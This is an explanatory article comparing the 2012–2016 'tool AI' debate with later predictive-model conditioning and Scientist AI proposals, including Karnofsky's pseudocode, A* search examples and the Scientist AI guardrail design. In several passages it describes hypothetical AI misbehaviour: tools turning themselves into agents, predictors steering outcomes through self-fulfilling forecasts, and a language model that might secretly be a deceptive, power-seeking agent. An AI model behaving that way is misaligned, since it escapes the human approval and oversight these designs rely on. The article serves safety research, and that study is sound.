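# Tool AI objections of 2012–2016 and their return against simulator and Scientist AI proposals

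## What was the tool AI proposal, and how did its critics answer it?

Tool AI is a proposed kind of very capable artificial intelligence that works out answers, plans or predictions and shows them to a person, who decides what to do with them. It takes no action itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the idea in 2011 and 2012 while criticizing the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that studied the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied within weeks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Gwern Branwen added further objections between 2012 and 2016. Researchers have since revived the non-acting design. From 2022 some proposed using language models purely as predictors of text or observations, and since 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have worked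 on "Scientist AI", a predictor meant to have no goals.

An agent is a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. For example, a self-driving car's software chooses how to turn the wheel based on where the turn will take the car. A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, computes options and displays them to a person. His standard example was Google Maps. An oracle is an AI that only outputs answers to questions. This definition doesn't restrict how the AI works internally, so some oracles could be agents that choose their answers for the effects those answers will have.

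The Singularity Institute expected a powerful AI to have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and to choose actions that make that number as high as possible. If the rule left out something people care about, a sufficiently capable AI would sacrifice that thing. The institute therefore worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that would be safe however capably it pursued them. Karnofsky asked why anyone should build an AI that pursues goals at all.

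### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky (2012) set out several objections to funding the institute in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012. A forum member soon reposted the part about tools as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* so that readers could discuss it separately.

Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour afterwards, as one can to any behaviour, but he argued that no single quantity drives its operation, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. He thought the same of most software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its programmers could as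 easily have had it list its top candidate answers with their scores.

He described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions with the same first step. Both use a fixed set of data D to calculate the action A that would do best on some parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well.

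The proposal depends on programmers being able to separate choosing an action from executing it. They could then replace the instruction to execute the action with one to display it, without making the system less intelligent. Karnofsky observed that nearly all modern software allows this. He also suspected, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence by its nature involves listing possible actions and scoring them before performing any.

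A tool built this way still ranks plans by their effects on the world, but it does not choose what to display based on how the display will affect the reader. Karnofsky therefore thought a tool could be mistaken without being deceptive. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but nothing in the program would favour a misleading summary. He wrote that it was a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" something. Several of the later objections concern this difference between how a tool ranks plans and how it chooses what to display.

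Karnofsky distinguished tools from the oracles that the institute had discussed. He had seen oracles described either as hostile agents confined in a box or as agents carefully built to want to answer helpfully. A tool would have neither kind of desire. The boundary was less firm than this suggests, because a tool that answers questions is also an oracle in the broad sense, and Karnofsky had called his design a form of oracle a year before.

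He also argued that the institute's own plan required an AI transparent enough for programmers to write its goals by hand, and that programmers who could do that should also be able to replace "execute" with "display". A design too opaque for that replacement, such as a copy of a human brain that nobody understands, would usually be too opaque for hand-written goals as well. This is a good argument against the institute's programme as it stood in 2012, but a weaker argument that tool AI will work, since both plans might fail if the machine is opaque.

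Karnofsky answered three replies that he had already met in conversation:

- **Self-improvement.** Some people expected general AI to arise from a program that rewrites its own code and thereby becomes an agent. Karnofsky thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement, stop, and yield a better tool.
- **Data collection.** A system that needs more information may have to act to get it. A tool would treat its data as fixed, he answered, and could recommend that people collect more.
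- **The race for power.** Rival groups might build agents anyway in order to get ahead. Karnofsky accepted that they might, but saw this as a reason for security measures against reckless builders, who would hardly stop to apply a theory of friendliness.

### The pseudocode of 2011

Karnofsky had worked most of this out a year earlier. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records his argument with Jaan Tallinn about the institute, which began by telephone on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until 24 June. Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, thought the institute's work valuable. On 13 May Karnofsky sketched a two-line program that feeds data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function and prints the result. On 18 May he sent a fuller version called "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as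 broad as a person's.

The program runs as follows, without the dollar signs that mark its variables:

1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())`. The program reads the user's request and turns it into a scoring rule. Karnofsky thought this needed no more than a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants.
2. `foreach action in all_possible_actions`. It goes through a fixed list of actions one at a time.
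3. `action_outcome = prediction_function(action, data)`. For each action it predicts what would happen, using a fixed data set larger than any person could process.
4. `utility = utility_function(action_outcome)`. It scores the predicted outcome by the user's rule.
5. `if (utility > leading_utility)`. When the score beats the best so far, it stores the action and the score as the new leaders.
6. `report(leading_action)`. It displays the winner through an interface like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions.

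In symbols, the program finds the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *f* is the prediction function, *D* the data and *U* the scoring rule, and then prints *a*. A programmer could turn it into an agent by changing only the last line, so that it carries out *a* instead of printing it. The program builds a new *U* from each request, and no line scores the report it prints.

Karnofsky asked which function Tallinn found worrying, and Tallinn named `prediction_function`. Tallinn later described it as "a rug" that hid all the potential problems, because the machine it belonged to was assumed to have general intelligence. Karnofsky thought the function only performed a calculation. He wrote that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same with better hardware and fewer distractions. The pseudocode could not settle the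 disagreement because it included the function's name but not its contents.

Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed less about how easily someone could turn the program into one that acts. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next step and carries it out. When he asked whether such an extension would be easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". Karnofsky argued that sensible people would not connect a tool to an acting program until they were very confident that it was safe. He also thought that a machine that helps its user get anything would be enormously dangerous in the hands of someone greedy or malicious, and he feared such a person more than he feared the machine.

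On 24 June Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as the claim that the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. He read Karnofsky as giving all three together a probability above 99%, while his own estimate was below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. He had said that a sudden AGI would likely be such a program, but he thought it even more likely that teams of people and narrower AI systems would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI arrived.

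### Yudkowsky's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the 2012 post and agreed that the institute had not dealt with tool AI "in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky quoted the remark at the top of the post and counted it in the institute's favour. Yudkowsky (2012) replied in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He made four connected points about what he preferred to call a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", a system that answers with plans and does not rewrite its own program.

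Yudkowsky first addressed the institute's usefulness. He argued that a planning oracle and an agent would look more alike on the inside than on the outside, because both need a model of the world and some way of locating the user's wishes within it. He would therefore want mostly the same team to build either. He compared the opposing view to thinking that an expert in selling oranges could not help a company that sells bananas.

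His second point was about the design. Instructions such as "describe the consequences to the user" sound harmless in English, but a programmer must replace them with mathematics, perhaps with a rule that selects explanations by how closely they bring the user's beliefs into line with the facts. The program would then be choosing what to display by its effect on the user. He also found four unexplained components in the pseudocode: the understanding of the user's wishes, the world model, the planner and the function that explains the result. The loop over all possible actions could not run on any hard problem, so the planner would have to search selectively. A machine that outdid people might have to invent new methods for this, as computer scientists had to do for Rubik's cube. The explanation could also fail, since people may be unable to check the reasons behind a superhuman plan. He concluded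 that an instruction only to make suggestions was "just more English", which would also have to be turned into mathematics.

Yudkowsky also answered Karnofsky's complaint that the institute had published practically nothing on why AGI should have to be an agent. He replied that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to the AI pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, and that the leading textbook covered the risks of AI in three and a half pages without mentioning it. Other critics had each accused the institute of overlooking a different solution that they considered obvious. He also disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions rather than acting on its own. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars apply stability control automatically, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

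Yudkowsky ended by arguing that the world needs full-time specialists to judge questions such as how much risk is removed by preventing a program from modifying itself, and how much by requiring a person to approve each plan. He admitted that he had not got far in stating precisely what human approval achieves.

Only the point about hidden dangers is a direct objection to tool AI as a design. The arguments about skills and specialists defend the institute, and would hold even if a tool were the best thing to build, a possibility that Yudkowsky left open. His list of pioneers shows that tool AI was not a consensus solution that the institute had perversely ignored, but it does not quite answer the complaint that the institute assumed agency without arguing for it. In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had considered a machine that only answers questions, and had replied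 that it would need goals "in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky knew the passage and found it vague.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to describe a tool AI mathematically. He started with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He proposed to compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and let users ask about its effects, but write no code to carry it out. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's equation ranks only patterns in the machine's own sensory input, and that its internal models can take any form, so a programmer would have no readable plan to print. He allowed that a superhuman planning oracle with thoughts people can interpret was "not unthinkable", but said it would be hard at the least. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had overcome similar difficulties. He said he could not understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations,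 yet the program predicts the outside world well and shows its predictions clearly.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* concedes a little more than the reply does. The commenter is very probably Yudkowsky, since the argument and example, Hutter's AIXI killing its user, are the same as the reply's. The commenter argues that correct mathematics is not much easier to find for a tool than for an agent, but did not mean "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential". This suggests that the two men disagreed more about the size of the safety benefit than about whether it existed.

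### Further objections, 2012–2016

Armstrong (2012) wrote *Tools versus agents* between Karnofsky's post in May and the middle of July, when another post linked to it. He argued that people can judge a complicated plan only through the tool's summary of it, so a badly specified summary can be as dangerous as a badly specified goal. He still rated a tool "slightly safer" than a free agent. The post also contains his better-known argument that the best-scoring plans will tend to turn the tool into an agent, because the AI is itself one of the resources a plan can use. He developed this argument in a separate post, *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014), on 4 July 2014.

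A commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised a different danger, that a strong predictor might model the effects of its own predictions and make ones that come true because people hear them. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed both oracles and tools in *Superintelligence* (2014), and warned that software that searches hard enough for solutions may begin to plan how it searches, and so behave like an agent even though nobody designed it to.

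Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Bostrom at length and adds two broader arguments. The first is that agents will displace tools in the market because they do the work people want done, without waiting for a human to approve each step. The second is that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to examine, compute and try learns better than one that takes its data as given.

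### What counts as anticipation

Many objections to the newer designs reach the same conclusion as an objection from 2012, so a reader can easily give the early critics too much credit. An early text anticipates a later objection only if it gives the same mechanism, not just the same conclusion.

The critics gave different reasons for claiming that tools become agents. Tallinn argued that a master program makes the conversion technically easy. Armstrong argued that the content of the plan turns the tool into an agent, whatever the user intended. Gwern made an economic argument that users convert the tool knowingly because they gain by it. A ban on autonomous products might stop the users Gwern describes without addressing the plan Armstrong describes. Anyone who warns today that firms will wrap predictors in acting code to please their customers is repeating Gwern's argument. The warning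 also repeats a point Tallinn made on 25 May 2011, that competing groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human.

The test also needs reliable dates. Gwern's essay wrongly dates Karnofsky's post to May 2013. The post is dated 11 May 2012, and other writers were linking to Yudkowsky's reply by 20 June of that year. More seriously, Gwern has kept revising the essay. It now refers to a May 2019 talk about YouTube's recommendations and to the human ratings that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and GPT-4. These passages cannot count as foresight in 2016. A passage that cites only work from 2016 or earlier may be from the original, but its citations do not prove that it is.

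In one of the additions, Gwern remarks that GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, could imitate agents well after learning only to predict text. He writes that until he saw this, the worry that a tool's internal planning might turn dangerous had seemed "mostly theoretical" to him.

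## What do predictive-model conditioning and Scientist AI propose?

Conditioning and Scientist AI both start from a predictor, a system trained to give accurate probabilities. Conditioning uses a language model as the predictor, and people get useful work from it by choosing the text or other observations it continues. Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true. Neither predictor has a step that scores possible actions, as Karnofsky's pseudocode does.

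### Next-token prediction and the simulator view

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, developers run it on passages that people wrote and penalize it by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token really follows such a passage. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

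GPT-3 learned in this way, and the text it produced could still contain plans, tests of hypotheses and persuasive arguments. In *Simulators*, Janus (2022) argued that the older vocabulary of AI safety fits such models badly because it assumes that the trained system and the agent people observe are the same thing. Janus wrote under a pseudonym while working at the company Conjecture. The essay compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both a walking person and a falling rock and don't share the person's aims. Janus called such a model a simulator and called the characters and processes in its text simulacra.

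In one of the essay's examples, a prompt describes a smuggler who must take radioactive material across several borders, and the model continues with plans that serve the smuggler's aim, involving contacts, bribes and a visa. If the story then turned to a customs officer, the model would predict the officer's attempts to stop the shipment just as readily. A character can also disappear when the scene changes, and several characters with conflicting aims can appear at once, so no single character's aim explains the model's output as a whole.

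Janus used the name "prediction orthogonality thesis" for the general claim that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. The claim combines the assumptions that agents can have any mixture of intelligence and goals and that a good enough predictor can predict agents. A better predictor does not necessarily produce more capable characters, because it also gets better at predicting people who make mistakes.

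Janus also pointed out that during training, a model like GPT-3 never generates text that becomes part of its own prompt, so training gives it no direct incentive to control what it will see next. People feed its output back into the prompt only afterwards, when they sample tokens and append them. Janus stated explicitly that the argument applies only if training has produced a predictor.

The blog Astral Codex Ten listed the older categories as agents, oracles and genies (systems that carry out an order and then wait for the next). Janus argued that a language model is none of these. Without further training, a model may continue a question with an answer, a joke or more questions, depending on how such a text would probably go on. To get a good answer, the user has to supply a context in which one is likely.

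### Conditioning a predictor

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) built a strategy on this in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treated the idea that a language model is a predictor as one possibility among several. It could also be a loose collection of rules of thumb, or a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They asked what people could safely do with a model if it did turn out to be a predictor.

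They gave two reasons for hope. First, they thought the prediction orthogonality thesis was basically right, so users could steer a predictor towards many kinds of output. Second, they thought that because prediction is a simple objective, training is more likely to produce a system that really pursues it than one that really pursues a more complicated goal.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" describes a predictor that forecasts observations, an idea taken from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagined an AI that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the correct prediction may still be a picture of the diamond in its vault. A language model's "camera" is the process that turns events into training data. People write things, websites publish them, and developers collect the text, filter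 it and split it into tokens. To predict this data well, a model needs some representation of the world that produced it.

Conditioning means giving the predictor a chosen context *c* and reading off a likely continuation *o*. If *w* stands for a possible state of the world, the calculation has the form

P(*o* | *c*) = Σ P(*o* | *w*, *c*) · P(*w* | *c*), summed over all *w*.

The first factor describes what people would observe next in each possible state of the world, and the second describes which states would best explain the context. No real model goes through every state, but Hubinger and colleagues thought a good predictor would in effect do something similar.

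The model can infer earlier conditions from later events. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. The same context can also lead to quite different inferences, depending on what the model already represents. If the context reports that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model that represents that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

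A user can condition the predictor only on observations. The user can include a web page that reports a solution to a problem, but cannot specify that the solution is correct. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues warned against using the predictor to plan directly, by choosing whichever action leads to the best predicted observations. This procedure might select an action after which people merely look happy on camera. It is close to the loop in Karnofsky's pseudocode. Hubinger and colleagues did think that predictions a few days to a week ahead might be usable for planning, though still "quite risky".

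The main proposal for conditioning predictive models was to have them predict useful work by people. A user could give the model an observation that a researcher has started a project and ask it to predict what would be observed of the results a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict what the researcher did in between, and the user gets the results without the wait. A more modest version would predict the work of one particular researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Many such days of work could be valuable even if the model never exceeded that researcher's ability.

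### An example: asking for an alignment paper

The paper's example was research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and always took the most probable next token. The model generated a statement that, unfortunately, no single solution exists. This is a reasonable prediction, since most articles with that title would not contain a solution.

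They then changed the title to begin with "ARC Technical Report", after the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report about the diamond. The new continuation claimed a full solution and outlined the sections that would present it. These outputs were not selected from many attempts. But the second context called for a document that claims to solve the problem, and the output did not show that the model had made its best attempt at a real solution. The model had also been trained further on human ratings, so the experiment was not a clean test of a pure predictor.

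A stronger request would be for a paper from the future, such as a 2050 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The authors at first included an example with a future date, but removed it when further tests left them unsure that the date had any real effect. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if it were in the present. When they asked a related model to judge whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The authors concluded, with little confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

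They suggested ways to make the request work better:

- **Train in order of date.** At every point in training the model would have processed only older text and would have to predict newer text, so a request about the future would resemble its training.
- **Label the training data.** Developers could attach the true date and web address to each document. A user could then condition on the label for a reliable website in 2050, which is stronger evidence than a date in the text.
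- **Add observations that rule out a joke.** A textbook that claims to solve alignment could be an April Fools' post. The context might show the page on several different days, together with technical reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements from known researchers.

Hubinger and colleagues did not decide whether users should ask a predictive model about the future or about an imaginary version of the present. A document from the future could contain more advanced work, but AI systems might have written it, and the group thought it highly unsafe to have a model predict the output of other AIs. They preferred to ask about settings in which people do the work without AI.

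### Do the authors still support conditioning?

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues called careful conditioning the safest known way to get capable work from AI systems, up to the limit of what any person or group could produce. They did not expect it to work at arbitrarily high capability levels. They were unsure whether models remain predictors after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

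In late 2025, Hubinger returned to part of the question, the danger that training on prediction alone might create a coherent misaligned model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he lowered his estimate of that danger from 5–10% to 1–5%. He wrote that training on a purely predictive objective should give "a predictor, not an agent", and that this had stayed true as models grew much larger. He said the main problem of this kind in practice had been misaligned personas, the characters a model presents.

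This is continued support for a premise of the 2023 paper, but not for its strategy. Someone can believe prediction training produces predictors and still think conditioning is a poor way to use them, or that conditioning matters less now that developers train their models further to be assistants.

### Scientist AI as proposed in 2025

Conditioning relies on predicting what people would write. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues regarded imitating people as dangerous in itself, because people deceive one another and try to preserve themselves. They proposed a system that explains human behaviour instead of imitating it.

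The 2025 design has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both components account for uncertainty, so if two theories explain the data equally well, the answer should reflect both.

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues described three ways Scientist AI could be used: as a tool for human researchers, as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose, or as an aid to building more intelligent AI safely. They also argued that probabilistic predictions would be enough to design good experiments, so scientific discovery would not need an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They expected the system to become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer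 to it.

### The three pillars of agency

*The Scientist AI*, a later paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, explains the design through three "pillars" of agency. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI. Each pillar is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model connected to the internet can send emails and run code.
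- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them. A chess engine prefers winning to losing.
- **Intelligence** covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows.

The test for goal-directedness is whether a system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, is neutral if its training objective measures only how well it predicts the categories. It has a preference if a programmer counts errors in one category double. Fornasiere and colleagues applied the same test to language models and concluded, much as janus did, that a model of human text has no goal relative to the text it learned from, but that further training or the program around it can easily give it one.

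LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to be as intelligent as possible, with few affordances and very little goal-directedness. Karnofsky's change from "execute" to "display" mainly removed an affordance, because his program still ranked outcomes. LawZero also aims to remove that ranking from the predictor.

### Statements, probabilities and the posterior

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, formalized the design mathematically. They begin with statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code that describe some definite property of the world. Each statement *s* has a variable *v* that equals 1 if *s* is true and 0 if it is false. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it isn't a valid statement, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. "Red is the best color" likewise becomes a statement about who prefers red.

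The data set *D* is a sequence of statements that the system takes as observed to be true. Before using the data, the system starts from a prior, *P*₀, which assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world. A causal model is a kind of program that specifies how some variables depend on others and on chance. The prior might, for example, favour models with shorter descriptions. Bayes' rule then gives each causal model *W* a new probability:

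*P*(*W* | *D*) ∝ *P*₀(*W*) · *P*₀(*D* | *W*).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A model gains probability relative to models that made the observed data less likely. The resulting distribution, the posterior, determines a probability for any statement *y* given any context *x*.

Nobody could calculate this posterior exactly for a realistic set of statements, so a neural network has to approximate it. This network, called the Predictor, gives the answer *Q*(*y* | *x*). The proposal requires a training objective *J*(*Q*) that equals zero when *Q* matches the posterior on every query and is greater than zero otherwise. The training must also satisfy consequence invariance, meaning that it never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions.

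Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "honest" in the technical sense that its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on any preference about the answers' effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are too thin, the prior is bad, or the network approximates the posterior poorly.

### From text to an answer

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the Predictor outputs 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", meaning that the statement has a 5% chance of being true. A language model can also assign a probability to that sentence, but its probability measures how likely the words are to appear in text. The two can differ because people might write some false sentences far more often than some true ones.

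The system would produce its answer in three stages:

1. **Ingest.** A program rewrites source material so that "someone claimed X" stays separate from "X is true", a step that LawZero calls contextualization. A rainfall measurement from a Montreal weather station could enter the data as a fact. A newspaper's forecast would enter as a record that the newspaper published it on a certain date.
2. **Predict.** The Predictor, trained on these records, receives the statement about rain and estimates its posterior probability.
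3. **Deploy.** Ordinary program code, the scaffold, decides whether to release the number. It can withhold an answer when the predicted added risk of harm passes a threshold.

The Predictor can return a number directly from the neural network. Bengio and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking. For a harder question, it can work with a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes other statements whose truth would help settle the question. The Predictor, not the Explainer, estimates whether those statements are true, and the system averages over the possibilities.

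For the rain query, the Explainer might propose "The temperature in Montreal will stay below freezing that day". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.9. It gives rain a probability of 0.02 if the statement is true and 0.32 if it is false. The answer is then

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05.

A real query could involve many proposed statements, and the system would sample sets of them and average the results. A mathematical conjecture shows more clearly why the Explainer is useful. A direct guess about whether it is true may be unreliable, but a good proof sketch lets the Predictor check one step at a time. The system can show the user the proposed statements along with the number.

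The Explainer also matters during training. Most text records what people claimed, so the data usually do not directly show whether a claim is true. When explaining a record that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. The Predictor then has to estimate whether X is true, and training can correct that estimate based on how well it helps explain the records.

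Fornasiere and colleagues describe a similar division of work between a "generator" and an "estimator". They argue that misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator don't make the system unsafe as long as the estimator judges them neutrally. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

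The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the scaffold has to organize any task that needs a sequence of them. Bengio and colleagues place any agency a task requires in the scaffold's code, where people can inspect the rules. A scaffold could also call an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check its actions, so the complete system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

For a public version of Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest accepting only questions of fact and refusing questions about how agents behave. For example, it would refuse to say what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. Conditioning's central technique is to ask what a capable person would produce, so a public Scientist AI would refuse the questions that make a conditioned predictor useful.

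### What exists and what remains a requirement

Hubinger and colleagues could use existing models to try simple forms of conditioning, but those models could not do the advanced research the strategy requires. Scientist AI needs a new kind of training data and a new training objective. Much of the 2026 paper consists of conditions that an implementation would have to meet.

The clearest case is contextualization, where Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewritten data must look like but provide no complete algorithm for producing them. They require an objective that only the posterior minimizes, but leave open how well a network of realistic size could approximate the posterior. They also assume that the Predictor will learn the intended meanings of factual statements, even in fields where nearly all the data record what people said. They support this assumption with informal arguments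 and propose tests, such as checking whether paraphrases and translations of a statement get consistent probabilities.

The paper's main safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, provided that dangerous Predictors are rare initially and that training does not greatly concentrate on them. The paper argues for these conditions but does not establish them for a specific system. It also defines the Predictor as a model that does not start from an existing language model, though it holds that experiments that retrain an existing one on contextualized data could still provide evidence about the approach.

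Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as "currently underway", with tests of each component at increasing scales. The rain query illustrates the intended input and output. LawZero does not present the figure of 0.05 as a forecast from a working Scientist AI.

### Which earlier texts do the new papers cite?

The new designs resemble Karnofsky's tool, but the papers proposing them cite a different literature. Hubinger and colleagues don't cite Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky's reply, Armstrong's posts on tools, or Gwern's essay. They do cite *Simulators* and a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke on safe uses of oracles. From the period of the tool debate, they cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 work on AI systems that optimize less strongly and a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on self-modifying AI.

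The formal paper by Bengio and colleagues omits the same texts from the tool debate, as well as *Simulators* and *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Its link to the period is a 2012 paper on oracles by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that tried to contain a finished superintelligence. They want to "train the AI within the box" so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 paper on the narrower problem of how to stop a predictor from influencing what it predicts. The executive summary of Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the comparison between advanced AI and a new, more intelligent species, not for its discussion of tools.

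Janus's *Simulators* addresses the older debate more directly. It names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as founders of the framework it criticizes, and quotes a reader who saw neither "Tool AI" nor "Oracle AI" in GPT-3.

The documented influence therefore comes mainly through research on oracles, with Armstrong as the most visible link. Authors may have known texts they did not cite. Hubinger, for example, could easily have known the debate, because he began the work on conditioning at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Given the reference lists, however, a similarity between the designs is not by itself evidence that one came from another.

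### The three designs compared

In Karnofsky's proposal, the tool searches for a good plan and the user carries it out. The newer designs, predictive-model conditioning and Scientist AI, move some or all of the planning out of the tool.

| | Karnofsky's tool | Conditioned predictor | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training objective** | Karnofsky specified none. The program scores predicted outcomes by a rule built from the user's request. | Accurate probabilities for text or other observations | Probabilities that match the posterior for true-or-false statements |
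| **Output** | The best-scoring action, with its likely results and some alternatives | A likely continuation of the chosen context, such as a research paper | The probability that a statement is true, sometimes with an explanation, or no answer |
| **Who acts** | The user | The people who read the continuation | The people who read the answer, or a separate AI agent whose actions the Predictor checks |
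| **Where planning should happen** | In the program's search through possible actions | In the predicted work of human authors, and in the user's choice of context | In people and in the scaffold's code. The Explainer looks for explanations, not actions. |

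## Does answering a hard question require planning?

Conditioning and Scientist AI both omit the step in Karnofsky's program that scores possible actions. Yudkowsky's objection about planning concerned a different step, the loop that goes through the actions one at a time. No computer can finish that loop on a hard problem, so a program has to choose which possibilities to examine. A predictor has no list of actions, but it also has to choose which answers to examine when a question has too many to check.

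Yudkowsky's argument of 2012 runs as follows:

1. On a hard problem, a planner cannot examine every possible action, so it must search selectively.
2. The answer it returns then depends on how it searches as well as on how it scores.
3. Scoring each candidate exactly does not help enough, because the program still has to find good candidates.
4. Finding better answers than people have found can require new search methods, and so original research and new code.

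### Exact scores and selective search

Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps does not compare every route. He would have started with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding paths. The program treats a map as points joined by roads of known length. For each point *n* that an unfinished route has reached, it computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the distance travelled so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight line to the destination. The program extends the route with the lowest *f*, and repeats this until the lowest value belongs to a route that has arrived. If *h* never overestimates, that route is a shortest one, even though the program ignored most of the alternatives.

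A* can still be too slow on a large map. Weighted A* multiplies *h*, the estimated distance to the destination, by a number *w* greater than 1, which favours points that seem close to the destination. It usually examines fewer routes, but it guarantees only that its route is at most *w* times as long as the shortest one.

A made-up trip can go through Ashby or Barton. Ashby is 20 km from the start and 36 km by road from the destination, or 35 km in a straight line. Barton is 40 km from the start, and a straight road covers the last 20 km. A* computes 20 + 35 = 55 for Ashby and 40 + 20 = 60 for Barton, so it extends the Ashby route first and returns a trip of 56 km. With *w* = 2, weighted A* computes 20 + 2 × 35 = 90 for Ashby and 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 for Barton, so it extends the Barton route first, arrives after 60 km, and stops because 60 is less than 90. Both programs measure roads exactly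 and prefer shorter trips, but they return different routes because they examine the routes in a different order.

Searching for a solution can be hard even when scoring one is easy, as with Rubik's cube. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions. Anyone can check a proposed solution by making the moves and counting them, but nobody has a simple formula for the number of moves between two positions, so a program has no perfect *h*. Yudkowsky recalled that it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

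He added that nobody could compute the shortest solution to every cube, which makes the problem sound slightly harder than it is. Since the late 1990s, programs had found shortest solutions for individual scrambled cubes, using a variant of A* that takes its estimates from large tables. The tables support his larger point, because researchers had to invent them.

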